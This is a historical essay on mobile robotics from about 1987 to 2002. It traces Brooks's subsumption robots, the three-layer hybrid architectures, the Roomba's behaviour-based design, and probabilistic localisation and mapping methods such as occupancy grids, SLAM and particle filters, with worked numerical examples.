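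In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could now run Lisp nearly as fast for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics declined until it too went bankrupt in 1993. Many customers also found that their expert systems failed on cases slightly outside their rules and were expensive to maintain, because each new rule could interfere with old ones.

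Brooks had a small part in this. In 1984 he had helped to found Lucid, which sold Lisp software for ordinary workstations. He had also used Lisp machines in his own research, where one controlled his robot Allen by radio. Lozano-Pérez had timed his path planner on another Lisp machine, a Symbolics 3600. Both groups could move their programs to cheaper computers, so the collapse hurt investors and suppliers more than robotics research.

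Brooks wrote in 1990 that small AI companies were folding and fewer people were coming to conferences. He said many large companies were using AI successfully, but mostly by applying techniques that researchers regarded as old.

### Strategic Computing and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing programme, partly in response to Japan's plan for a new generation of intelligent computers. It spent about a billion dollars over ten years on chips, parallel computers, AI software and three military demonstrations. The Air Force was to get an assistant for fighter pilots, the Navy a system for managing battles, and the Army a self-driving vehicle.

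Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle near Denver. It had eight wheels and carried a colour camera, a laser range scanner and racks of computers. Its road-following software used the sense-model-plan-act design. A vision program produced a geometric description of the road's edges, and another program computed a path between them. In 1985 the vehicle drove about a kilometre at 3 km/h. A year later it covered 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h, and by 1987 it had reached about 20 km/h.

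These results compare well with those of Shakey or the Cart, and they depended largely on faster computers. But the vehicle drove mainly on one road, whose appearance changed with the time of day and the weather. Shadows and mud could look like the edge of the pavement, as moving shadows had confused the Cart. The engineers had to keep adjusting the vision program.

In 1987 the Hughes Artificial Intelligence Center tested a different controller on the same vehicle, this time off the road. A planner chose a route from a digital map, while fast modules running in parallel steered around rocks and gullies. The vehicle covered about 600 m of rough ground at 3 km/h. DARPA's largest robot project was therefore already combining a planner with reactive modules of the kind Brooks recommended. In 1991 Brooks listed the Hughes centre among his sponsors.

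Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and cut spending on AI. He regarded expert systems as clever programming with little scientific content, and wanted to concentrate on areas where he expected faster progress, such as parallel computers. The land vehicle demonstrations ended soon afterwards, well short of the programme's original aims. DARPA continued to fund research on self-driving vehicles, especially at Carnegie Mellon University.

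### What the funding record shows about the two camps

The AI winter cannot have caused Brooks's rejection of planning, which began during the boom. He published his new design in 1985 and wrote *Intelligence without representation* for the workshop in 1987. But the winter was a good time for him to present his approach, in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, as the way forward for a field that had lost direction.

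Brooks kept his sponsors through the downturn. In 1991 he acknowledged support from DARPA under an Office of Naval Research contract (N00014-85-K-0124), from the Office of Naval Research itself under another contract, and from Hughes, Siemens and Mazda. Judging by their numbers, the two contracts began in 1985 and 1986, before the downturn, and both were still funding research four years into it. His robots also needed little computing power, so they were cheap to run.

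On the other side of the debate, Ginsberg had support in 1989 from the National Science Foundation, the Rockwell Palo Alto Laboratory and General Dynamics. Lozano-Pérez and his colleagues continued to publish on Handey until 1992. Around 1990, DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory began a large new programme of research on symbolic planning for military logistics. One product was DART, which US planners used in 1991 to schedule the transport of troops and equipment to the Persian Gulf. DARPA officials said DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in 30 years. DART scheduled ships and aircraft from database records, so it did not have to recognise anything in camera images.

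This evidence is limited because acknowledgements name sponsors but give no amounts. Chapman also cites contract N00014-85-K-0124 in his reply to Ginsberg, and describes it as support for the whole laboratory's AI research. Such a contract can continue for years while money moves between groups or the total shrinks. The record can show that neither camp lost its main backers, but it cannot rule out that one or both received less money.

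With that limitation, the AI winter appears to have overlapped with the dispute without deciding it. It most clearly hurt companies that sold expert systems and Lisp machines, followed by DARPA's big demonstrations. The land vehicle was the only large project it hurt that used sense-model-plan-act, so the planners probably lost more than Brooks did, at least in vehicles. Manipulation planning suffered separately, because American orders for industrial robots fell in the second half of the 1980s as General Motors and other carmakers cut back. Brooks's robots had no comparable market to lose, because they had yet to do a job that anyone would pay for. Attempts to give them one soon ran into engineering problems that had little to do with funding.

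## Why behaviour-based robots stalled, and the hybrid designs that followed, 1989 to 2002

Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty soda cans from people's offices. This was the closest that any of the laboratory's robots came to a useful job. Jonathan Connell described Herbert in his 1989 MIT thesis, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*. It ran more than 40 processes on 24 small processors, located cans with a laser range finder and reached them with an arm that felt its way forward. Gat calls Herbert the high point of the subsumption architecture and suspects that it also marked the method's limit, since no later subsumption robot had matched it by the late 1990s.

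### One can, module by module

Herbert's processors could exchange very little data. By Brooks's account, each could send at most ten packets of 24 bits a second, which makes 240 bits. The laser scanner produced a depth image of 256 by 32 points every second. At one byte per point, a single image would need

`256 × 32 × 8 / 240 ≈ 273 seconds`

to cross one of these links, so the modules that controlled the arm could not have used the images even if Connell had wanted them to. He did not. None of the modules that produced behaviour sent messages to any other. Each one read some sensors and passed its commands to an arbitration network, which determined the commands that reached the motors.

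In a complete retrieval, Herbert used modules for avoiding obstacles and following walls to move through the offices until its scanner, which covered a 60-degree swath out to about 12 feet, detected a can-shaped object. Once Herbert had stopped in front of the can, a set of 15 behaviours moved the arm about until sensors on the hand detected the can, then brought the two fingers to either side of it. The hand closed by reflex, which caused the arm to retract, and Herbert followed its fixed rules to return home.

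Each step starts when a sensor detects the change made by the previous step, so the system needs no record of how far the retrieval has got. The arm could handle many different cluttered desktops because it searched each one afresh.

### Good parts and an unreliable whole

Connell demonstrated the parts of Herbert's task separately. According to Brooks, Herbert could avoid obstacles and follow walls, recognise objects that looked like soda cans in real time, and use its arm to find a can and pick it up. But Brooks reported only one performance of the whole task, and Gat found no record of a flawless one. These statements can both be true if something went slightly wrong in that run.

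Some simple arithmetic, meant only as an illustration, shows how good parts can add up to an unreliable robot. Suppose that a run has five stages, that each works 90% of the time, and that failures in one stage do not affect the others. Then all five work together in

`0.9^5 ≈ 0.59`

or 59% of runs. Herbert also had a chip that worked loose at least every 15 minutes on average. If such faults strike at random and a run takes 15 minutes, the chance of getting through without one is at most 37%, which brings the total down to about 22%.

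A robot that succeeds one time in five would have produced more than one complete run unless its builders tried very rarely. Some stages therefore probably succeeded less than 90% of the time, or their failures were connected. For instance, if a robot stops at a slight angle to the desk, its arm has a harder search.

If the robot can detect a failure and retry the stage once with the same odds, each stage's success rate rises to 99%, and all five stages succeed in 95% of runs. Herbert could repeat an action, since a can still on the desk could trigger the same modules again. But it could not record that an attempt had failed, so it could not decide to approach from the other side of the desk.

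### Limits that Connell found

Connell named several weaknesses of his design. Herbert had no map, so it could not work out a detour. If someone closed a door on its way home, its program had no record that another door led to the same corridor.

It could also go round in loops. A module without memory always responds to the same readings in the same way. If the wall-following rules take the robot around a block of offices and back to where it began, it sets off on the same circuit again unless the readings have changed. Toto's network of landmarks addressed both problems, but Toto had no arm and only had to travel from place to place.

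The third weakness comes from having modules signal to each other through the world. Stationary wheels are a useful sign that the can finder has finished, but the wheels may also stop because a person is standing in the way, and the arm's modules can't distinguish the two cases. A single message from the can finder would have removed the ambiguity. Connell could add further conditions, such as an object in front of the hand, but a person's leg might satisfy that one too.

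### Hartley and Pipitone's experiments

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone met the same difficulty when they tried Brooks's method. In a 1991 paper, *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture*, which Gat quotes at length, they reported that communicating through the world was useful only in a few cases, because very similar states of the world could call for different actions depending on the context.

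Hartley and Pipitone's main complaint was that the subsumption architecture was not modular enough. A higher layer works by interfering with the inside of a lower one, so nobody can design the two independently, and the higher layers become increasingly complicated. Allen's explore layer, for example, fed its headings into the Avoid module in place of the random ones. If a programmer rewrites Avoid to expect a speed with each heading, the explore layer stops working. Hartley and Pipitone found that even a small change to the vehicle or to a low-level behaviour could force them to redesign the whole controller. In 1985 Brooks had raised much the same objection to the sense-model-plan-act design, in which a change to one stage spread to its neighbours.

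They also doubted the ranking of layers. Calling one behaviour higher than another was sometimes arbitrary, and sometimes the lower one should take priority. For example, a robot on its way to a can should still stop at the top of a staircase.

*Experiences with the subsumption architecture* describes another trial of the method, using a simulator built for testing layered controllers. The paper raises the complexity of large systems and the duplication of code as issues. Duplication is hard to avoid when modules share no data, because two modules that both need the distance to a wall must each compute it.

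Brooks had dealt with part of this by 1990. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* describes a new programming language that groups state machines into units called behaviours. Machines within a behaviour can share stored values, but one behaviour cannot access another's internals. A programmer can therefore rewrite the internals of Avoid without breaking other behaviours, as long as its inputs and outputs stay the same. The language does not settle which behaviour should take priority, since behaviours still override one another's messages.

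Brooks also argued that subsumption programs were not hard to debug, because anyone watching the robot could see at a glance how it was dealing with its surroundings. This seems right for Genghis, because he could switch off its later stages one at a time. It is less convincing for Herbert. Its 40 processes form 780 pairs, and any pair may interact through the desk, the can or the position of the arm, so seeing the arm miss the can doesn't show why it missed.

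His own list of unsolved problems included how to combine information from several sensors in cases that really required it. A robot with a single sensor also needs to combine information when one reading contradicts the previous one.

### When a wall disappears from the readings

When a sonar pulse glances off a smooth wall, the sensor reports open space. A robot that does not store its previous readings cannot use them to detect the error.

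Gat explains how this can turn a harmless error into a collision. A robot follows a wall on its right by turning towards the wall when the sonar on that side reads too far and away when it reads too near. If it turns too far towards the wall, the pulse glances off and the sonar reads as if the wall were a long way off. The robot then turns towards the wall even more, until it hits the wall or a separate safety routine stops it. An open door has a similar effect.

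Alfred, a cylindrical robot one foot across that Gat describes, needed very little memory to avoid this. Its program stored the last believable distance to the wall and the heading at that moment, and rejected any reading that was much greater. If the last good reading was 0.5 m and the next was 4 m, Alfred ignored the new reading and turned back to its stored heading, which usually took it past a doorway or brought the wall back into range. If it travelled more than two metres without a valid reading, it stopped.

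Alfred's speed control was just as cautious. The robot slowed as soon as it detected an obstacle but sped up again only after a series of clear readings, so a few missing echoes in a cluttered room had little effect on its speed.

The stored distance is a tiny model of the world, and it can be wrong. If the wall really ends, Alfred drives on for up to two metres in the belief that it is still there. Planners had suffered from this kind of error on a much larger scale, when a whole plan rested on a model that had gone out of date. Brooks's remedy was to store as little as possible, which makes the robot depend entirely on its latest readings. Alfred's programmers accepted some stale information, with a limit on how long it could do harm. (Later robots stored probabilities of obstacles instead of a single remembered distance.)

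### Tooth and Rocky III

Some of Brooks's critics kept his layers but connected them differently. Tooth, finished in the summer of 1989, was one of the first robots built this way. It measured 30 by 20 cm and had two 8-bit microcontrollers with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Tooth searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up with a gripper and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. A year later, Rocky III did a similar job outdoors with the same control method.

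In a subsumption program, a higher layer replaces a lower layer's result with its own. In Tooth and Rocky III, the higher layer gave the lower one an input or advice, such as a heading, and left it to work out the movement. The difference is smaller than Gat suggests, because Allen's explore layer also supplied a heading, which the layer below combined with the repulsion from obstacles. But Allen's programmer had to override a signal inside the lower layer to do this, whereas Tooth's lower layer had an input for the purpose.

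Gat reports that Tooth and Rocky III ran many dozens of trials without failing. Herbert managed one complete retrieval at best. Gat acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair to Herbert, because finding a soda can in laser depth images is much harder than Tooth's task with its simple sensors. We cannot tell from it how much of the difference came from the connections between layers, but it does show that a robot with no central model and almost no memory chips could fetch things reliably when the task suited its sensors.

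None of these robots could take on a new task without a new program. Tooth's program made it collect small objects, and Herbert's made it collect cans. A programmer would have had to rewrite Tooth's code to make it leave the cups alone and inspect three places in a given order. Shakey had been slow and confined to its special rooms, but a person could type in a new goal and STRIPS would search for a plan to achieve it.

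### Three layers sorted by memory

By about 1991 three groups had arrived at nearly the same design, more or less independently. Connell, who had programmed Herbert, led one of them and was now building a robot with a symbolic layer on top. Peter Bonasso and Gat led the others. All three groups placed a slow planner above a set of fast reactive behaviours and connected them with a sequencer, a program that decides which behaviour should run next. James Firby's 1989 Yale thesis contains the earliest description of such a three-layer architecture. Hughes had already run a planner with reactive modules on DARPA's land vehicle in 1987, but without this standard middle layer.

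Gat argues that the number three follows from what a program has to store. Some algorithms need no stored information, some need a record of the past, and some produce predictions about the future. Each kind goes wrong in its own way and runs at its own speed, so each gets a layer:

| Layer | What it stores | Time it may take | Its work on Alfred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | Nothing, or values that expire quickly | A short, fixed time for every cycle | Stopping, steering around obstacles, following walls |
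| Sequencer | Memories of what has happened | Short compared with changes around the robot, so no searching | Trying one door after another, recording turns along a wall |
| Deliberator | Predictions, such as plans | Long enough for the robot to change behaviour several times | Matching the turns to a map, planning a path |

Alfred's two-metre memory of a wall can stay in the controller because it expires, but a list of the doors the robot has already tried has to last, so it belongs in the sequencer.

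The sequencer addresses a serious weakness in Herbert, which did not detect failed behaviours and repeat them. Gat asks that each behaviour in the controller be able to detect when it has failed, because no algorithm can succeed every time on a real robot. The sequencer can then repeat the behaviour, choose another or call the planner. Shakey's PLANEX also skipped and repeated steps, but it checked only after each action and had no fast controller below it to keep the robot safe while an action was under way.

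Gat gives two reasons for preferring a sequencer to Schoppers's universal plans, which assign an action to every possible situation. First, a robot often cannot tell which situation it is in, especially after something unexpected happens. Second, a universal plan selects actions from the present situation alone, ignoring what the robot has just been doing, which is often the best clue to its situation.

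The groups disagreed about which layer should be in control. In Bonasso's version, later called 3T, the planner produces a plan and the sequencer carries it out. In Gat's version, ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in control and calls the planner when needed, for example to find a route between two rooms. A slow planner does less harm in ATLANTIS because the robot can do something useful while the planner runs.

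### Alfred in the maze

Alfred entered two events at the 1993 robot contest of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It came second in the first, in which it had to leave a furnished room through one of three possible doors and cross an open area full of boxes. The program needed no planning for this. Alfred wandered at random for a minute, estimated its position from the farthest points it had reached in each direction, and then tried the doors in turn with a time limit for each.

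The other event took place in a maze. Alfred had a complete map but did not know where on the map it was. It had to search for a coffeepot and deliver it:

1. The controller drove the robot to the nearest object, and the sequencer checked that this was a wall by following it for two metres.
2. The robot continued along the wall while the sequencer recorded each turn.
3. After every turn, the deliberator compared the record with the shapes of all the walls on the map. If, say, only one wall had two left turns followed by a right, that sequence fixed the robot's position.
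4. The deliberator planned paths to the places where the coffeepot might be, and from there to the destination.

No other robot completed this event. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days, and the basic behaviours took fewer than 200 lines. Both of the deliberator's jobs were simple exhaustive searches, which Gat calls trivial by the standards of AI. Simple searches were enough because the layers below dealt with missing echoes and unexpected obstacles, so the deliberator had to consider only corridors and turns.

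The result is impressive, but the organisers had made the task easier, much as Shakey's simplified rooms had. The map was complete and accurate, the maze had plain walls, and Alfred's programmer had entered the map a second time as a list of wall shapes. Alfred also could not detect a coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when one was near. The contest tested whether a three-layer system could behave reliably when given reliable facts, but not how a robot might obtain those facts itself.

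Gat presents the three layers as a summary of what had worked, not as a consequence of theory. Alfred itself departed from this scheme in places. Its response to a collision, for example, ran in the controller because the motors would have strained against the obstacle while the sequencer reacted. Even so, Gat counted at least half a dozen robots with some version of the design and called it the de facto standard. Bryson and Stein wrote in *Modularity and Design in Reactive Intelligence* that such architectures "dominate autonomous robotics".

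### Brooks's case against keeping a planner

Brooks had objected to this kind of compromise before most of these robots existed. In *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next*, Brooks (1987) described any planner as an abstraction barrier. The planner issues commands such as "go through the door" without specifying how the robot should move, so a lower level has to work out the movements. That level can be another planner or a program that simply does the right thing. If such a program works at the lower level, Brooks asked, why not replace the planner above it too, and so on up the hierarchy?

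On this view, a hybrid only postpones the planner's difficulties. Good reactive layers handle small problems for the planner, but it still needs facts about the world expressed as symbols and has to search among them. When the tasks grow, it therefore meets the same limits at a higher level.

Alfred gives some support to each side. Its search stayed small because the maze was small, and a person supplied its facts. Gat concedes that the three-layer architecture largely ignores sensor processing, learning and world modelling, which is where Brooks thought the hard problems lay. But Brooks had no replacement for the planner at the top. A robot that must visit three rooms in the shortest total time has to compare possible routes, and neither Herbert nor Tooth could do that. Postponing the limits was also very useful to an engineer who needed a robot to find its way around a single building.

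By 1990 Brooks was more guarded. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* he wrote that the symbolic and behaviour-based approaches seemed somewhat complementary, since the first offered sophisticated reasoning in simplified settings and the second performed simple tasks in noisy ones. He thought it worth asking whether combining them would be more powerful, but declined to pursue the question.

John Leonard, who was finishing his doctorate around that time, later recalled an argument with Brooks. He described it in a 2015 panel discussion at MIT, which MIT OpenCourseWare has published. Leonard had asked when Brooks would build a robot that knew its position, and Brooks answered that he did not know his own position. Leonard said that he liked the layering but never accepted doing without representation. Most builders of three-layer robots had also kept both layering and representation.

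### Cog

In 1993 Brooks's group began work on a much more ambitious robot, Cog. It had a head with moving cameras, a torso and two arms, all roughly in human proportions. Brooks had said that his approach could account for human intelligence as well as insect-like walking, and Cog was the attempt to extend it that far. A few years later, Gat noted that no results had appeared yet.

The papers that followed describe individual skills. Cog could turn its eyes to a moving target, and it learned through repeated attempts to point its arm at something it saw, whereas programmers had set most of the connections in Brooks's earlier robots by hand. It could also turn a crank and move a saw back and forth, using circuits that adjusted the arm's rhythm to the resistance it met. These skills were advances in controlling a humanoid body, but they fell far short of the intelligence Brooks had hoped to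 reach.

Some of the programming style remained in use after the project ended. Giorgio Metta, who worked with Brooks at MIT and later helped to build the humanoid iCub, said in the same MIT OpenCourseWare discussion that iCub's message-passing software started there. Its users can connect modules without changing them, using scripts that set when one module overrides another. Metta called this subsumption in spirit, but said the team had not set out to build a subsumption architecture.

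### How much subsumption was in the Roomba

The behaviour-based approach did reach a mass market with a more modest robot, the Roomba. Brooks had founded iRobot in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had worked on Tooth. In 1999 two of its engineers, Joe Jones and Paul Sandin, proposed a cheap floor cleaner, and management gave them $10,000 and two weeks to build a prototype. iRobot launched the cleaner in September 2002.

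Jones (2020), in *Don't Fear the Robot*, says he designs robots with behaviour-based programming, and explains the Roomba using two behaviours. Cruise ignores all sensors and constantly tells the motors to drive forward. Escape does nothing until the bumper closes a switch, then turns the robot away from the side of the collision. If both send commands at once, code called an arbiter gives Escape control of the motors because it has the higher priority. The robot therefore drives until it hits something, turns until the way is clear and drives on. Jones adds that the real program had more behaviours.

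*Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (Jones and Mass, 2004), a patent that iRobot filed three months before the launch, describes behaviours as layers of control that run in parallel, with an arbiter that selects among them by priority. The preferred version runs on a processor with 256 bytes of working memory and 16 kilobytes of program storage. The robot has no map and no planner. It starts by driving in a widening spiral, then alternates between bouncing off obstacles and following their edges. In some versions it switches to following an edge after a random number of bumps, between about 5 and 15.

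The Roomba is clearly a behaviour-based robot, but it resembles Brooks's 1986 design only loosely. In Brooks's design, a higher layer altered signals inside the layers below. The Roomba's behaviours all sent their commands to a separate arbiter, which is closer to Herbert's arbitration network. Escape, the more basic reflex, overrode Cruise, in line with Hartley and Pipitone's remark that the lower level should sometimes win. The program also stored a few facts about the past, such as the running time and the average distance between bumps, and used counts and distances to switch between modes. In a three-layer robot, the sequencer would do this. The patent describes a preferred design, which may not match the code in the robots sold, so the exact mix of approaches remains uncertain.

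Floor cleaning suited such a program because mistakes cost only time. A robot that crosses the same patch twice has wasted a few seconds, whereas Herbert could spoil a whole retrieval by missing the can once. The waste was considerable, though. As a rough model, suppose that the robot's path falls at random across an empty room, and let *T* be the time in which a robot that never repeated itself would clean everything. After time *t* the share of the floor it has cleaned is

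`1 − e^(−t/T)`

which is 63% at *t* = *T* and reaches 98% only at about 3.9*T*. Jones and Mass put the actual figure at about five times as long. Furniture makes matters worse, because it divides a room into chambers and the robot may run out of power before it has wandered into all of them. Following edges was partly a way to get it from one chamber to the next.

Competing cleaners that tried to avoid covering the same floor twice had to track their position. RoboScrub navigated by laser and needed bar-code targets around the room, with at least four in view at any time. Cye counted wheel turns from a fixed starting spot and could get lost when its wheels slipped. Jones had considered driving the Roomba in parallel rows, but around 2000 a tracking system would have added more than $1,000 to its cost.

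## Probability for locating, mapping and planning, 1985 to 2005

A robot that tracks its position by counting wheel turns, as Cye did, stores a single position. When a wheel slips, that position becomes wrong, and nothing in the program indicates the error. Planning programs treated such stored facts as true, and Brooks's programs stored as few of them as possible. From about 1985, a third group of researchers kept an internal model but also recorded how uncertain each part of it was, so that later sensor readings could correct earlier mistakes.

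Hans Moravec, who had worked on the Stanford Cart, came to this idea partly through his own failures. He argued in *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots* that the trouble with most robot models was their hard edges. If a program misplaces an object's edge, everything it infers from that edge may be wrong too. He thought most AI-based robot controllers had this weakness, including several from his own laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

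Moravec called the Cart's method of measuring distance the most error-tolerant step in an otherwise brittle program. To measure the distance to a feature, the Cart took nine pictures from a sliding camera and compared them in pairs, which gave 36 estimates. The program added these up in an array of 1,000 cells, each standing for a small range of distances, and took the highest peak as the distance. If it had picked out the wrong feature in one picture, the eight pairs that included that picture produced eight small peaks, while the other 28 combined into one large peak.

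### The Bayes filter

The general method behind such programs is the Bayes filter. It stores a probability for every state the robot might be in, and updates these probabilities in two steps:

`prediction: b⁻(x) = sum over all x′ of p(x | u, x′) × b(x′)`

`correction: b(x) = α × p(z | x) × b⁻(x)`

- *x* is a possible state of the robot now, such as a position and heading, and *x′* is a possible state before its latest movement.
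- *u* is the movement, and *p(x | u, x′)* is the probability that it takes the robot from *x′* to *x*. This is the motion model.
- *z* is the new sensor reading, and *p(z | x)* is the probability of getting that reading in state *x*. This is the sensor model.
- *b(x′)* is the probability of *x′* before the movement, *b⁻(x)* the probability of *x* after the movement but before the reading, and *b(x)* the probability after both.
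- *α* is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a ring-shaped corridor is divided into ten cells, with doors beside cells 2, 4 and 9. The robot has a map of the doors but could be anywhere, so each cell starts with a 10% probability of being the robot's location. Its door detector fires 80% of the time beside a door and 10% of the time elsewhere.

1. The detector fires. The correction step multiplies the three door cells by 0.8 and the others by 0.1, then rescales. Each door cell now has a probability of 26% and each of the others 3%.
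2. The robot drives forward two cells. Allowing for wheel slip, the motion model gives an 80% chance that it really covers two cells, and 10% each that it covers one or three. The prediction step moves the probabilities along and spreads them out. Cell 4, two cells on from the door at cell 2, now has 21%. So do cells 6 and 1, which are two cells on from the other doors.
3. The detector fires again. Cells 6 and 1 have no doors, so their probabilities fall. Cell 4 rises to 55%, and the next most likely cell has 14%.

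A program that chose one door after the first reading would have been wrong about three times out of four. The filter kept all three possibilities until the second reading distinguished between them.

The method assumes that the state includes everything relevant to the next reading. This is called the Markov assumption, after the mathematician Andrey Markov. If the state is only the robot's position, the assumption fails when a person stands in front of the sensor.

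### Occupancy grids

Moravec and Elfes (1984) used probabilities to build a map in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, which appeared at a conference in March 1985. Their robot, Neptune, had a ring of 24 sonars of a type Polaroid sold for focusing cameras. Each sonar measured distance to about 1%, but its beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo from 3 m away could come from anywhere on an arc 1.6 m long.

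They mapped places instead of objects, dividing the floor into a grid of cells and storing in each cell the evidence that something occupied it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984*, each echo weakly raised the evidence for all the cells along the arc and strongly lowered it in the wedge between the arc and the sensor. When the robot moved and measured again, the new wedge covered part of the old arc and lowered the evidence there. After a few hundred readings and less than a second of computing, the map covered a thousand square feet and located objects to within a foot.

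The update is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a cell is occupied divided by the probability that it is empty:

`new odds = old odds × p(z | occupied) / p(z | empty)`

A cell starts at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1. Two independent readings each favour "occupied" by 7 to 3:

`1 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9 ≈ 5.4`

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, here 49/58, or about 0.84. Moravec's laboratory adopted this Bayesian version a few years after the 1984 program, which stored two numbers for each cell, one for "occupied" and one for "empty". Both started at zero, and the program combined them using formulas that Moravec later called ad hoc.

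Suppose the next sonar pulse glances off the object and the sensor reports open space. If this reading favours "empty" by 7 to 3, the odds fall back to 7/3 and the probability to 0.70. The cell is still probably occupied, so the robot steers around it. A robot that used only its latest reading would have driven on. The grid handles this case without a special rule like Alfred's about the last believable distance to a wall.

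The protection depends on how much weight the program gives an empty reading. If such a reading counts 9 to 1 towards "empty", a single missed echo after two hits lowers the probability of an object to 0.38, and the robot may well hit it. After five hits, the same miss leaves the probability at 0.88. A robot that takes many readings as it approaches is much safer than one that takes only one or two.

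The robot Neptune crossed a cluttered laboratory 30 feet long using less than a minute of computer time. The laboratory's fastest stereo vision program had needed 30 to 60 seconds per metre. *Learning Sensor Models for Evidence Grids* (Moravec and Blackwell, 1991) reports that the older vision programs had got a robot through a 30-metre obstacle course about three times in four, while the grid programs hardly ever failed at a similar task, but it gives no count of the grid runs.

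### A corridor that defeated the sensor model

The clutter in the laboratory had helped because it had surfaces at many angles to reflect the sonar. In a smooth corridor four feet wide, the same program produced an unrecognisable map, because about seven readings in eight came from pulses that had bounced off the walls as if from a mirror.

Multiplying odds is correct only if the readings are independent, which Moravec and Blackwell admitted they "dangerously assume". Ten pulses that glance off the same wall at the same angle all produce the same error, but the formula counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence. If each reading favours "empty" by 7 to 3, the estimated probability that a cell in the wall is occupied falls from 0.5 to 0.0002.

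Moravec and Blackwell could not write a good enough sensor model by hand, so they had a program find one. They described the sonar using a formula with nine adjustable numbers, such as the width of the beam and the uncertainty in range. The robot took 648 readings along the corridor, and the researchers drew the correct map themselves. The program changed the nine numbers little by little, keeping changes that brought its map closer to the correct one. This took several weeks on a workstation and several days on a parallel computer.

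Moravec and Blackwell scored each map in bits. A perfect map of the corridor scored 578, and a map with 0.5 in every cell scored zero. The hand-written model scored far below zero because it assigned high confidence to wrong values. The best learned model scored about 424, which they considered good enough for most navigation. But in a simulated laboratory, the model learned in the corridor left places far from the robot's path uncertain, though the hand-written model had mapped them well. They tuned and scored the learned model on the same corridor, so the score does not measure how well it would work in another one.

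### Mapping and locating at the same time

A grid's accuracy is limited by how well the robot knows its own position. Neptune estimated its position by counting wheel turns, without correcting the drift. Moravec proposed blurring the older parts of a map after each movement, so that old readings would gradually fade to "unknown".

Another remedy was to match two maps. A program slid and turned one over the other until their occupied cells lined up, which gave the robot's position to within about six inches and its heading to within about three degrees. Robots from the company Denning used this method to drive long routes for hours while people walked around them. They stopped at key intersections, where they took three seconds to build a map and three more to match it with the stored one.

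This works if the stored map is right. In an unfamiliar building, the robot must know its position to build a map, but it needs the map to find its position. Researchers later named this problem simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. Randall Smith, Matthew Self and Peter Cheeseman worked out the basis for a solution at SRI in the second half of the 1980s. They put the positions of the robot and all landmarks into one list of numbers and stored how the errors in these numbers were related.

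Suppose a robot drives about 10 m down a corridor, and wheel slip leaves its position uncertain by 0.5 m (one standard deviation). From there it measures door A at 3 m ahead and door B at 4 m, each to within 0.1 m. Door A is therefore at 13 m and door B at 14 m, both uncertain by

`√(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.51 m`

Most of this error is shared. If the robot has really travelled 10.4 m, both doors are 0.4 m further along than the map shows. If the robot then learns from a building plan that door B is at 14.4 m, the filter moves its estimate of door B by 0.4 m and its estimates of door A and the robot by 0.38 m. The uncertainty about door A drops from 0.51 m to 0.14 m, although the robot has not measured it again. A program that stored a separate error for each door would have corrected only door B.

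A robot usually gets such a correction by returning to a place it passed early on, when its position estimate was still accurate. Recognising that place improves the map of the whole loop.

Smith, Self and Cheeseman used an extended Kalman filter, a Bayes filter that describes all uncertainty with bell curves. For *n* landmarks on a flat floor, the table of related errors has (2*n* + 3)² entries, or about 41,000 for 100 landmarks and 4 million for 1,000, and each new reading can change all of them. The filter also needs each reading to be matched to the correct landmark. If a reading of door A is matched to door B, the mistake distorts the whole map, and a single bell curve cannot keep both possibilities open until later readings show which door it was.

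John Leonard, who had argued with Brooks about representation, later worked on simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) with Hugh Durrant-Whyte at Oxford. SLAM researchers accepted that a robot could not determine its position exactly, but they thought it could estimate how large its error might be.

### Monte Carlo localisation

A fine grid can represent that a robot may be at either A or B, but it takes a lot of memory and computation. To track a robot's position and heading in a hall 30 m square, with 15 cm cells and 2-degree steps, a program needs 200 × 200 × 180 cells, or 7.2 million. Nearly all of them soon have a probability close to zero.

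In 1999 Frank Dellaert, Dieter Fox, Wolfram Burgard and Sebastian Thrun published a cheaper method, Monte Carlo localisation. It replaces the cells with a set of guesses, called particles, each of which is one exact position and heading:

1. Scatter perhaps a thousand particles over the map at random.
2. When the robot moves, move every particle by the same amount plus a small random error.
3. When a reading arrives, give each particle a weight equal to the probability of that reading at its position.
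4. Draw a new set of a thousand particles from the old one, choosing each with a chance proportional to its weight. Good guesses appear several times and bad ones disappear.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the Bayes filter's prediction, and steps 3 and 4 are its correction. In the ring corridor, a thousand particles would start with about 100 in each cell. After the first door reading, about 258 would be beside each door and about 32 in each of the other cells, so the program would use more of its computing time on the places where the robot is likely to be.

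The method can fail when no particle is near the robot's true position, for instance after someone has carried the robot to another room. Drawing new particles from the existing ones then only produces more wrong guesses. A common remedy is to add a few random particles at every step.

Particles also helped with SLAM. In 2002 Michael Montemerlo, Thrun and two colleagues introduced FastSLAM, in which each particle is a guess about the robot's whole path and has its own map. For a given path, the errors in the landmarks' estimated positions are no longer related, so the program can store a small separate estimate for each landmark. It can also identify a door as A in one particle and B in another.

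### Rhino and Minerva

Museums were a harder test of these methods than laboratories. In May 1997 a robot called Rhino guided visitors through the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1999) report in *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* that Rhino gave tours to more than 2,000 people over six days, moving at up to 80 cm per second. It covered 18.6 km in 47 hours of operation and had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. One came from an error in its estimated position. The others came from hardware faults, often batteries that the team had changed too late, and from objects missing from the hand-drawn map.

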